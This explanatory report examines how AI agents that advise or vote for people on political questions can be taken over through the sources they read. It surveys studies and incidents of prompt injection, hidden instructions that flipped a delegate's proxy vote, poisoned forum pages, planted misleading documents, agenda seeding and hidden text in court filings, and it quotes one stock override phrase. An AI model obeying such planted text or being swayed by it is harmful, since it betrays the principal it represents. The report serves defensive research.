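# Security requirements for political AI agents that read hostile sources

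## What a political delegate agent is and how one can be taken over

A political delegate agent, or delegate for short, is an AI system that advises, negotiates or votes on political questions for someone else. The person or group it acts for is its principal. A delegate keeps a record of the principal's values, instructions and limits, called the mandate. A mandate might record that the principal rents a flat, dislikes new taxes, cares a good deal about bus service, and wants to decide anything related to abortion herself. The company or public body that runs the software is the operator. Everything else the delegate reads is untrusted content, which includes nearly all useful political material, such as bills, official voter guides, news, campaign leaflets and neighbours' arguments.

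Content is "untrusted" if its writer has no right to give the delegate orders, even if the content is true. An accurate cost estimate from the city treasurer is untrusted, and so is a forged one. A delegate has to read such material to do its job, and many of the people who write it want to change the delegate's vote.

### How a language-model agent works

The delegates discussed today run on large language models. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. By itself it only produces text, but it becomes an agent when developers connect it to ordinary software that gives it tools. To search the web, for instance, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow,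 Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form of this loop, called ReAct. The model receives the user's goal and the latest page, picks one action, and receives the result before picking the next, so what it reads at one step can change what it does at the following one.

All of this text forms a single stream. The operator's standing instructions usually come first, then the mandate and the principal's request, then documents as they arrive. The model retains nothing between sessions, so the software saves notes to a file as its memory and pastes them into the same stream next time. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public platform built this way, where agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a free-text memory of what it learns, and writes an opinion from that memory when it joins a debate. In autonomous mode it does this on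 a timer, without involving the user.

### One ballot measure, from reading to vote

Suppose a city puts Measure B on the ballot. The measure would fund bus lanes with a $300 million bond, repaid through a property tax. The principal is the renter described above.

The software starts the model with the operator's instructions and the mandate. The model requests the text of the measure and the official guide, which mentions that landlords may pass some of the tax on to tenants. It then searches further and finds a newspaper analysis, the websites of both campaigns, a report from a transport institute not mentioned in its memory, and a forum thread. The mandate counts better buses in the measure's favour and a new tax against it, so the answer depends on how much rents would rise. The newspaper estimates $4 a month and the institute $60. The model accepts the newspaper's figure and drafts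 a yes with two sentences of reasons. It then shows the draft to the principal or, if the mandate allows, calls the tool that casts the vote. Finally, it saves the note "supports transit bonds when the cost to tenants is low" to memory.

The vote depended on one number that a stranger supplied. Because of the note, that number will also influence next year's decisions, long after the newspaper article has left the stream.

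### Prompt injection, and why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was at the start of the document above. The chatbot revealed its operator's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves text where an agent will read it, without using the system directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's model that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. A delegate is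 exposed mainly to the indirect form because its work consists of reading what other people have written.

Security engineers have dealt with a similar attack on databases that programs query in a language called SQL. A careless website inserts a visitor's input directly into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can make the database run it. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare because developers could prevent them with parameterised queries. In a parameterised query, the program gives the database a query with a blank in it, and the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value for that blank, never as a command.

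David C explains that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions; it only predicts the next token. Developers can wrap outside text in tags, train models to put the operator's instructions first, or screen incoming pages for attacks. These measures make injection harder, but they impose a distinction that the model itself does not make. Lists of forbidden phrases work least well, because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways. David C thinks prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection largely did.

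The post's advice is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. If nobody can rule out the confusion, designers should limit the damage with ordinary code outside the model. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This works tolerably for an email assistant but is awkward for a delegate, which has to read campaign leaflets to do its job. A campaign manager has no right to cast the principal's vote, so a delegate that has just read the campaign's leaflet would lose that right too.

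### Two forms of takeover

Unlike a name typed into a web form, which should never change the database query, an argument about Measure B is supposed to influence the agent's vote. Even if instructions could be perfectly separated from data, that would not settle which data should influence the vote, or how much.

Chow and colleagues distinguish two goals an attacker may have. In control-flow hijacking, injected text makes the agent do something outside the user's task, as when a forum post sends it to a settings page to leak private data. In outcome manipulation, the agent still does the user's task, but injected text changes the result, as when a seller's text leads a shopping agent to buy a counterfeit. The corresponding attacks on a delegate are control hijack and judgment manipulation.

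A control hijack of the Measure B delegate could start with a reader's comment under the newspaper article. Invisible text in the comment instructs any AI system to send its user's full political profile to an address before continuing. If the delegate complies, a campaign consultant obtains the mandate. The principal loses something valuable, but the attack leaves a visible trace because the log records a message that the task did not require.

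In an example of judgment manipulation, the transport institute's report with the $60 estimate contains a hidden line telling AI readers that this is the official figure and that lower estimates are out of date. The delegate reads the same sources as before, works on the same question, and votes no. Every action in the log is one the principal asked for, and "no" was always a permitted answer. The attacker may not need a hidden order if a confident false table has the same effect.

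Some of the strongest defences address only the control hijack. Chow and colleagues' own agent, Baya, writes its whole program before it opens a live page, so nothing on the page can add a step. On a benchmark of web pages with planted injections no attack on it succeeded, against 16.2% and 25.5% for two agents of the ordinary reactive kind. That is a good result, and outcome manipulation is explicitly out of its scope. Page content may still select among branches that the program already contains, and yes and no on Measure B are two such branches. Nor can a designer simply cut the vote off from the reading, since a delegate that no evidence can move is useless. It should change its mind for good reasons and for no others. (Judgment integrity is the name for part of this: adding irrelevant material to the sources leaves the decision as it was.)

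### What exists now and what is still a proposal

The parts of a delegate exist in separate systems, at very different stages.

The oldest proposal is augmented democracy, which César Hidalgo introduced in 2018. Software agents would let citizens take part more often and in finer detail, somewhere between electing representatives and voting on everything directly. It remains a research programme. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes its main Brazilian experiment, which Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo first published in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, from a pool of 67 drawn from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on half of the volunteers, describing each person by traits such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning,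 and had the models predict the other half's choices.

The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, got about 77% right, where guessing gets 50%. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always pick Lula's proposals and people on the right always pick Bolsonaro's. The models also got between 65% and 77% right on choices between two proposals from the same programme, where the bundle rule gives no answer.

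This is weaker evidence about delegates than it looks, because the models had only a demographic description of each test volunteer. A real delegate would also have a record of what its principal had said and chosen before, so it might well do better. The models tested were small, and newer ones have long overtaken them. Still, getting nearly one choice in four wrong would be hard to accept from anything that votes. The errors were also uneven, with all six models predicting liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and college graduates' choices better than everyone else's.

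Habermolt, the platform of Low and colleagues, comes closer to a working delegate, although its output is a non-binding consensus statement. By May 2026 it had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. The team measured how similar the opinions within each debate were (1 means the same content). Opinions that agents wrote on their own from memory averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of these. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues take this as a hint, not proof, that the agents express the model's leanings instead of the user's. The similarity also matters for security, because a text that sways one such agent would probably sway many.

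Users can correct what their agent wrote, and the platform emails them each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them. But Low and Duys report in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, their July 2026 account of the project, that getting users to come back was at least as hard as representing them faithfully. Any safeguard that relies on users noticing a bad vote therefore has to account for those who don't come back.

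Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are blockchain bodies whose members vote with tokens on software changes and spending. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent gathered the proposal, forum discussion, voting patterns and market data, then picked one option. Its pick matched the actual outcome 92.5% of the time, against 76.6% for the average regular voter. However, most of these votes were lopsided, and the median winner had 99% of the voting power. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had 60% or less, the agent's pick matched the outcome 54.2% of the time.

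The agent does not seem to have simply copied the running tally, since a version without the discussion or the tally still matched 91.7% of outcomes. More importantly, the agent had no principal and was instructed to maximise the organisation's long-term growth. The study therefore shows that a model can often anticipate a majority, but provides little evidence on whether it can represent a member who disagrees with one. It was also a simulation on past votes. When Capponi and colleagues wrote, personal voting agents for DAO members were still proposals and experiments, including a proposal at Arbitrum that they cite. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on AI agents and blockchains and found only isolated work on agents in governance, with no common account of its security.

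The largest deployment is in corporate voting. Asset managers vote at company meetings on the shares they hold for clients, and have long relied on recommendations from two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm replaced both with an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, for its US votes, which Fortune (2026) called the first such move by a major asset manager. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), the platform will manage voting, analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers. On that description, Proxy IQ advises the people who decide the votes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) lists a stewardship team of 31 and still describes the full in-house technology platform as something the firm intends to implement.

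US regulators have so far drawn a similar line. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports a January 2026 speech by Brian Daly, who directs the Securities and Exchange Commission's investment management division. Daly said that advisers may use AI to help decide proxy votes, but that models that can also execute their own recommendations should not replace human judgment. In the same speech, quoted by ESG Dive, he described an agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements and assesses them "against your expressed values". Such an agent would in effect be a delegate, and what it read would come largely from company managements with an interest in the result.

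### The case for delegates and the doubts

The case for delegation starts from people's lack of time for politics. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, points out that voter guides often run to several dense pages per question. Few people could work through a ballot with hundreds of items, but a delegate could settle the questions that its principal's record clearly answers and ask the principal about the rest. Turnout is also lower among poorer voters, and equal access to delegates might narrow the gap. Low participation is especially severe in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), where often well below 10% of eligible members take part. Low and Duys add that citizens' assemblies, the usual remedy for shallow participation, seat only a few dozen people at a time. They argue that delegates should join deliberations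 that would otherwise stay closed to the public, without displacing anyone already taking part. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the delegate speaks for its principal and not for the author of something it has read.

There are also doubts beyond accuracy. Part of the value of democracy lies in taking part, because people who argue with one another come to see other interests and revise their own views. A delegate that only reports their existing preferences skips that step. Sending software to speak for an excluded group is a poor substitute for letting the group in. A democracy can ask the losing side to accept a result because they can see how it came about and challenge it, but a language model's reasoning is too opaque for an ordinary citizen to check, even with full access to its internals. Supporters of delegation concede much of this. The AI Frontiers excerpt warns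 that the capacity for self-government could atrophy, and Low and Duys accept that being able to predict a person's preferences does not give an agent authority to act on that person's behalf. These objections apply much less strongly to a delegate that summarises a ballot and suggests a vote than to one that casts it.

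## How hostile sources reach a delegate and change its vote

Delegates that advise and delegates that vote read the same material, and the same people want to influence their conclusions. Those people differ mainly in how much of the material they control.

### Attackers and what they control

Whoever writes a proposal has the surest way to reach a delegate, because the delegate may miss a newspaper article but has to read the text it is voting on. The sponsors of Measure B write the measure, and its opponents write the argument against it in the official guide. Campaigns and foreign states have to get the delegate to find their material, and foreign states use more websites to do it. On a platform such as Habermolt, the other participants' agents post directly in the debate that the delegate reads.

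| Attacker | What it controls | Route to the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal author | The proposal and its supporting statement | The delegate has to read them |
| Campaign | Its own websites and adverts, and its comments or edits on pages that other people run | Web search |
| Foreign state | Networks of websites that publish in bulk | Web search, and possibly the text on which developers train models |
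| Other participants and their agents | Opinions, offers and messages | The platform delivers them |

Much of the evidence on web search comes from studies of research agents, which search the web over several rounds and write a report with citations. A delegate does much the same before it votes. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of such systems and grades attackers by their access. In 23 of the studies, the attacker can only publish new pages. In three, the attacker can edit existing pages, for instance by adding a forum comment, and in two, the attacker can insert entries into the search results. None of the studies includes an attacker who controls the search service, and none tested a full poisoning attack on a commercial research product. Most of the success rates below therefore come from open-source agents and simulated searches.

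A delegate's searches can also leak information. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which an observer who saw only an agent's queries could infer what the user was researching and some of the private facts behind it. A campaign that saw a delegate's queries could learn what the delegate's principal cares about and tailor its writing to those concerns.

### Text inside the proposal

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andy Hall tested the proposal author's route on corporate votes. Hall built a personal delegate on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it what amounts to a mandate: a preference for transparency, scepticism of concentrated power, and a dislike of proposals that put ideology in place of evidence. In the test case, Microsoft shareholders proposed that the company publish a report on how its AI might endanger human rights. The delegate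 recommended voting no, reasoning that the human rights language masked a contested ideological question outside the company's remit. Hall recognised this reasoning as his own.

Hall then hid a message in the proposal using Unicode characters that a model can read but a person cannot see. The message addressed AI voting advisers, described the proposal as a routine request for transparency, claimed that large asset managers and both main advisory firms supported it, and ended with an order to vote for it. With this message in place, the delegate changed its vote to yes.

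The message combined an order with false claims, so the test cannot show which of them changed the vote. Hall thinks the delegate believed the endorsements. That would be more worrying, because a filter that removed the order would have left the claims in place. It would also mean that the delegate gave weight to endorsements, which its mandate, as Hall describes it, did not mention. Hall reports one changed vote and no success rate, and adds that leading models often notice and object to hidden text of this kind.

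The second system imitated ISS, the proxy advisory firm. Hall wrote ISS's principles into the standing instructions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and compared its recommendations with those of ISS on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. Small changes in wording, such as stressing long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to stakeholders, noticeably changed the rate of agreement. Hall seems to have tuned the instructions on the same 35 proposals, so agreement on new ones might be lower.

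This time Hall looked for visible changes to a proposal that would shift the recommendation. Various changes shifted the baseline model's recommendation, but most didn't shift the ISS version's. The exception was a proposal that Disney publish a quantitative report on its diversity programmes. ISS had opposed it, and so did the adviser, arguing that it strayed from oversight into running the company. Hall then added a section that looked like a framework for evaluating the proposal, describing the subject as a priority for institutional investors and stating that major asset managers had publicly backed such ideas. The adviser changed its recommendation to support.

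Hall concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. The result is still useful because the added text was in plain view and a detailed set of principles did not stop it from changing the vote. Hall found a way to flip the personal delegate in about ten minutes, and a professional campaign would have months. Hall expects campaigns to test draft ballot measures on the major models, as they now test slogans on focus groups. A drafter would need to test against only three systems if those three handled most votes.

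### Opinions from other participants

One participant in a group deliberation can attack the result for everyone. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) studies models that read several people's opinions and write a statement the group might agree on. The opinions came from a 2023 British experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which groups of about five people wrote their views on questions such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Gudiño and colleagues sampled opinions on 62 policy questions and replaced one opinion in each group with an attack. Three small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B Instruct, then wrote the group statements.

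The researchers used up to 80 versions of the attack on each group. Some versions told the model to ignore its task, while others falsely said the task was finished and set a new one. Some supported the policy and others criticised it. Each also used one of five rhetorical strategies: emotional appeals, false expert authority, made-up statistics, direct orders, or the claim that the group could never agree. A classifier labelled every statement as for, against or ambiguous, and the researchers counted how often the label matched the one given without the attack.

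All three models were vulnerable. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible were more effective than emotional appeals or invented statistics, although the margins of error were wide. Responses to statements on education and the environment shifted more easily than responses to those on infrastructure, public spending and tax. Attacks also succeeded more often when the shift favoured positions in the Conservative and Reform UK manifestos than when it favoured those of the Greens, the Scottish and Welsh nationalists and other left-wing parties that support independence. This last difference is unexplained and may not hold for other models or questions.

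The balance of opinion within the group made the clearest difference to whether attacks succeeded. The researchers scored each opinion as +1 (for), 0 (ambiguous) or −1 (against) and averaged the scores to get the group's net position. Attacks succeeded most often when the net position was close to zero, partly because changing one opinion can then change the overall result. In a group with two people for, two against and one unsure, the net position is 0. If the attacker replaces the unsure opinion with a supportive one, it rises to +0.2, and even a model that only counted opinions would report a lean in favour. In a group with four for and one against, turning one supporter into an opponent lowers the net position from +0.6 to +0.2, which is still in favour.

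So some of the measured vulnerability near zero comes from the swapped opinion, not the manipulative wording. A control that put a sincere opinion in the same place would separate the two effects. Even with the team's defences and no attack, the models also sometimes gave a clear yes or no for an evenly split group. A group that is actually divided is still vulnerable, because a small push is enough to decide the outcome. A delegate with one principal may be similarly vulnerable where its mandate supports both sides, as it does on Measure B, but the study did not test that.

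### Comments and pages that the agent finds

A campaign that cannot edit the proposal may still be able to edit other material the delegate reads. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) observed in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research agents return to the same few forum threads, videos and wiki pages however a user words the question. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms where the public supplies the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions.

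The WARP attack adds about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the public page that comes up most often on a topic. The attacker does not need to know the user's question or the agent's searches. To avoid changing real web pages, the researchers intercepted the search results and added the words there. The altered text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. In those runs, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name, or 22% to 37% of all runs. In a harder version, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. The added words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, but 18% to 31% of all reports still mentioned the name.

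When the agents had retrieved the altered text, they included an invented roadside-assistance firm in 45% to 100% of their reports, but an unknown cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models are more likely to discount claims about cryptocurrency.

These figures count mentions, and a report can mention something without recommending it over everything else. The questions were also about restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling subscriptions, not politics. But political questions may be just as exposed, because Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political queries went to user-generated pages. Among commercial products, such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either product, because they would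 have had to post false content on the live web.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent's final report endorses a false conclusion as its own, which is closer to a changed vote. They picked a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generated documents that argued for it, with no instructions to AI readers. They made these documents searchable by two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro). No report reached the false conclusion without the documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one document. Adding more made little difference, and the average peaked at 61% with three.

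Appearance affected the result more than quantity. Documents that looked like research papers led to the false conclusion in 61% of reports, blogs in 53%, news articles in 44% and social media posts in 37.5%. Attributing the document to a prestigious institution instead of an obscure one raised the rate from 46% to 61%. Timing had the largest effect. A document succeeded 40.5% of the time when it arrived before the research began and 85.5% of the time when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report, presumably because no further reading could contradict it. A delegate that checks for late news just before it votes would be reading when a false document is most likely to succeed.

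Search ranking made little difference. The false conclusion appeared in 66.2% of reports when the documents were at the top of the results and in 64.5% when they were at the bottom. In the WARP experiments, an altered page had no effect if the search did not return it. An attacker therefore has to get a page into the results, but may gain little by raising its rank.

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search tools check every document, and kept only those that all five classed as misleading. Three of the five models later ran the agents. These three often accepted a misleading document's conclusion when it was one source among many, even though they had recognised it as misleading when checking it was their only task.

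The team also tested Gemini Deep Research. Its reports reached the false conclusion 27% of the time with one document and 54% with three. The rate was 8% when the documents came from low-authority institutions. The researchers had to supply the documents as local files rather than let the product find them, and an agent might reasonably give more weight to a user's own files than to a web page. The result may therefore overstate the risk from the open web.

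A source can impair a delegate's judgment without being false. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which entirely true but distracting documents lowered search agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points. This is a direct failure of judgment integrity, and fact-checking the documents would not prevent it.

### The questions the agent thinks to ask

An attacker can also change the criteria the agent uses to compare its options, without altering the existing facts. Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding. A research agent chooses its later searches based on what it has already read, so a page that introduces a new criterion can lead it to search for evidence the attacker has prepared.

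The study tested this in an artificial web about shopping. It covered 20 product categories, each with five invented products scored on four ordinary criteria. In each category, one product was clearly the best, leading on three criteria, and the attacker's product was third best. The agent searched for three rounds and then ranked the products. It ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3, each with extended reasoning switched off. The study took 3,520 runs.

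Every attack used three web pages. In the first kind of attack, the pages praised the attacker's product as the best overall. The second kind added a sentence telling AI systems to rank it first. In agenda seeding, one page was a buying guide that agreed with mainstream opinion and did not mention the attacker's product, but said most reviews overlook a certain measure of quality, which the researchers had invented. The other two pages discussed this measure and reported that the attacker's product was far ahead on it. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent made the attacker's product its top pick.

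| Content of the attacker's three pages | Well-covered topics | Thinly covered topics |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the product | 0% | 6% |
| Praise, plus an order to AI readers | 5% | 1% |
| A new criterion on which the product leads | 16% | 28% |

Without an attack, the agent picked the best product every time. Under agenda seeding, it did so 80% of the time on well-covered topics and 64% of the time on thinly covered ones. Praise failed because most of the other pages contradicted it. No other page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it, and at least 96% of the reports discussed it.

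The agents searched for the invented measure in 72% of runs on well-covered topics and 88% on thinly covered ones. Steering those searches helped the attacker but was not essential, because an ordinary first search often found the prepared pages. On thinly covered topics, the attack succeeded in 47.5% of runs with Qwen, 30% with Kimi and 7.5% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek included the invented measure in every report but usually did not use it to decide the ranking. Noticing a criterion is evidently a separate step from giving it weight, and a delegate needs to get the weighting right.

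On Measure B, the equivalent would be a sober voter guide that presents some ratio nobody else reports as the real test of a transit bond, together with two technical pages that give the measure a bad score on that ratio. A delegate may have some protection because, unlike the shopping agent, it has a mandate that sets out what matters. But no mandate lists every relevant consideration, and honest campaigns also propose new ones.

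### Memory, other agents and the principal

Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper, sort attacks by the part of the agent's work that they target. As The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* summarises them, the six classes are:

- content injection, which hides instructions in parts of a page that people do not see
- semantic manipulation, which uses emotive or authoritative language to distort the agent's reasoning
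- cognitive state traps, which plant false material in its memory or document store
- behavioural control, which makes it take actions such as disclosing private data
- systemic traps, which exploit many agents at once
- human-in-the-loop traps, which use the agent's output to mislead the person who supervises it

Franklin says that every type has a working demonstration and that attackers can combine them. In this report's terms, behavioural control is control hijack, and semantic manipulation is a form of judgment manipulation. Hall's test on the Microsoft proposal showed that hidden instructions can be used for either.

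Two of the classes add routes that the experiments above did not cover. In the first, an attacker divides a message among several sources so that it takes effect only when agents combine what they have read, which could easily happen where delegates exchange arguments. The second matters for delegates that only advise. If the principal approves votes based on a summary, an attacker who controls the summary has most of what is needed to change the vote, especially once the principal has grown used to approving. According to The Decoder, the researchers consider this second class largely unexplored.

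### What people have already tried

Court records contain some of the best-documented attempts. In a Connecticut lawsuit, plaintiff Matthew Elliott filed a motion on July 24, 2026 that contained tiny white text on a white background. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the court's description of the text, which directed any AI model that read the document to agree with the filing. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, a person working at the court noticed it, and the judge pointed out that the court does not use AI to process documents. Elliott kept hiding messages after a warning and later described this as an audit of the court. Security Affairs' *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* reports that the judge took away Elliott's right to file electronically.

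Lawyers in Brazil have used hidden prompts against AI tools that courts actually use. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a court that fined two lawyers for invisible text telling its AI tools not to challenge their petition. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes how Galileu, the labour court's own AI tool, detected a hidden prompt from a lawyer in Salvador. These attempts all failed, but a hidden message that worked would be much less likely to appear in a court decision.

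People have made similar attempts elsewhere. Gudiño and colleagues note that some academics have hidden statements in their papers to influence AI-written peer reviews. A large survey of live web pages by Khodayari and colleagues, cited by Luo and colleagues, found that most injected instructions were invisible to human readers. After a draft of the WARP paper became public, moderators of Reddit groups on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already planting content there to influence AI answers, and at least one group changed its moderation practices. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and the agent recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

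Evidence on foreign states is harder to interpret. The best-known case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and signs that models had absorbed some of them.

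The attempt is well documented, but its effect is disputed. Greene and Shapiro (2026) report in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, and question the Kremlin's account more than half the time when they present it. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier studies exaggerated the problem by asking a few models a small number of questions.

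Two other studies from 2026 give more cause for concern. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about the claims of a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that, on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.

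The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Greene and Shapiro asked about the war in Ukraine, on which a chatbot can find thousands of independent reports, while the Global Disinformation Index chose subjects on which it would find almost none. Agenda seeding also worked better on thinly covered topics in the laboratory. None of these audits measured votes, and none of the incidents above involved a political delegate. But if the pattern holds for delegates, a national referendum would be among the harder targets. Water boards, minor bond measures and routine shareholder proposals would be easier, because a delegate may find only a handful of pages about them. Those are also the votes that people are most likely to hand to a delegate, and influencing them does not take the resources of a state.

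## What a source may legitimately change in a delegate's decision

A delegate would be safest if nothing a stranger wrote could affect its vote. Software can come close to this for simple decisions, and Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) measured the benefit and acknowledged the drawback in *Same Facts, Different Decision*. They worked with typed decision models, which answer only with an option, a probability or a score. Injected orders rarely work on such models. In earlier tests by other researchers, injected orders steered Jev, a commercial typed decision model, to the attacker's answer in 1.8% of cases.

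Wang and colleagues attacked Jev with arguments instead. They added comments, labelled as external, that argued for a different reading of the facts already in the case, without giving orders or stating new facts. The comments changed Jev's answer to a wrong one on 75 (34.7%) of the 216 test questions it had answered correctly. For five other models, the rate was 47% to 67%. Telling Jev that the comments were unverified opinions that must not change its answer blocked only 41 of the 75 attacks. The questions were ordinary reading and reasoning tests, not political ones.

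Wang and colleagues' defence, the Provenance Gate, blocked all 75. It labels material by whether the source that supplied it has the authority to change the facts of a case. The gate runs the model on the authorised material alone and returns that decision. If adding outsiders' comments changes the model's decision, the gate holds back the change and reports it. As long as the labels are correct, outsiders cannot affect the result, because the query that produces it contains none of their text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate also holds back comments that point out genuine errors, and they suggest sending these through an authorised reviewer.

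The same rule would make a political delegate useless. If only the principal and the operator had authority, the Measure B delegate could not use the text of the measure, because its sponsors wrote it. If the operator also authorised that text and the city treasurer's estimates, the delegate could vote, but a newspaper report of a mistake by the treasurer could not change the delegate's decision. Authorising the estimates would also be a political choice, since the treasurer may work for the council that proposed the measure. Chow and colleagues note a similar problem in shopping, where an agent cannot summarise product reviews without reading what the reviewers wrote.

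Wang and colleagues write the correct decision as a rule applied to the facts of the case. A delegate's rule comes from its mandate, and its facts come mostly from strangers. A source may therefore change the delegate's vote by providing evidence about the facts. It may not change the rule, the task or the delegate's permissions, and text that provides no evidence should change nothing.

### Four integrity properties

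This requirement is one part of a wider definition of a secure agent. In the position paper *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the machine does what the source code prescribes. By analogy, an agent is secure if its actions carry out what its user intended, and Qu and colleagues argue that this takes four properties:

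- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. A delegate that emails the mandate to a campaign because a web page told it to lacks this property.
- **Data flow integrity:** data goes only where its origin allows. A delegate would break this rule by copying its principal's income into a message to another participant.
- **Judgment integrity:** decisions follow from the user's objectives, and hostile text in the sources does not distort them.
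- **Tool integrity:** every add-on does what it declares and nothing else. A ballot-lookup plug-in that secretly copies the mandate violates this.

Instruction integrity allows a user to give authority to an outside text, for instance by telling the agent to follow a recipe. A principal could likewise tell a delegate to vote as her union recommends. The union's recommendation would then count as her own instruction on that vote, but not on anything else.

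Qu and colleagues compared eleven existing defences with the four properties, judging each by its design rather than by running new attacks. They rated none as fully enforcing judgment integrity, five as partially enforcing it (PromptArmor, PIA-Detection, IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw), and six as not enforcing it (TaskShield, Progent, CaMeL, DRIFT, NemoClaw and SafeClaw-R). Even a partial rating may mean little for a delegate. PromptArmor and PIA-Detection received theirs for detecting injected instructions, which does not protect against a misleading argument. CaMeL gets the top rating for both instruction and data flow integrity because it derives its sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, but it does not protect the model's assessment of what it reads.

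This gap exists because a tool call is a structured object, so software can keep untrusted text away from it or track which data went into it, whereas a judgment about a bond measure can't be separated from the untrusted text, which is its evidence.

### Judgment integrity as a formula

Qu and colleagues write judgment integrity as an equation:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

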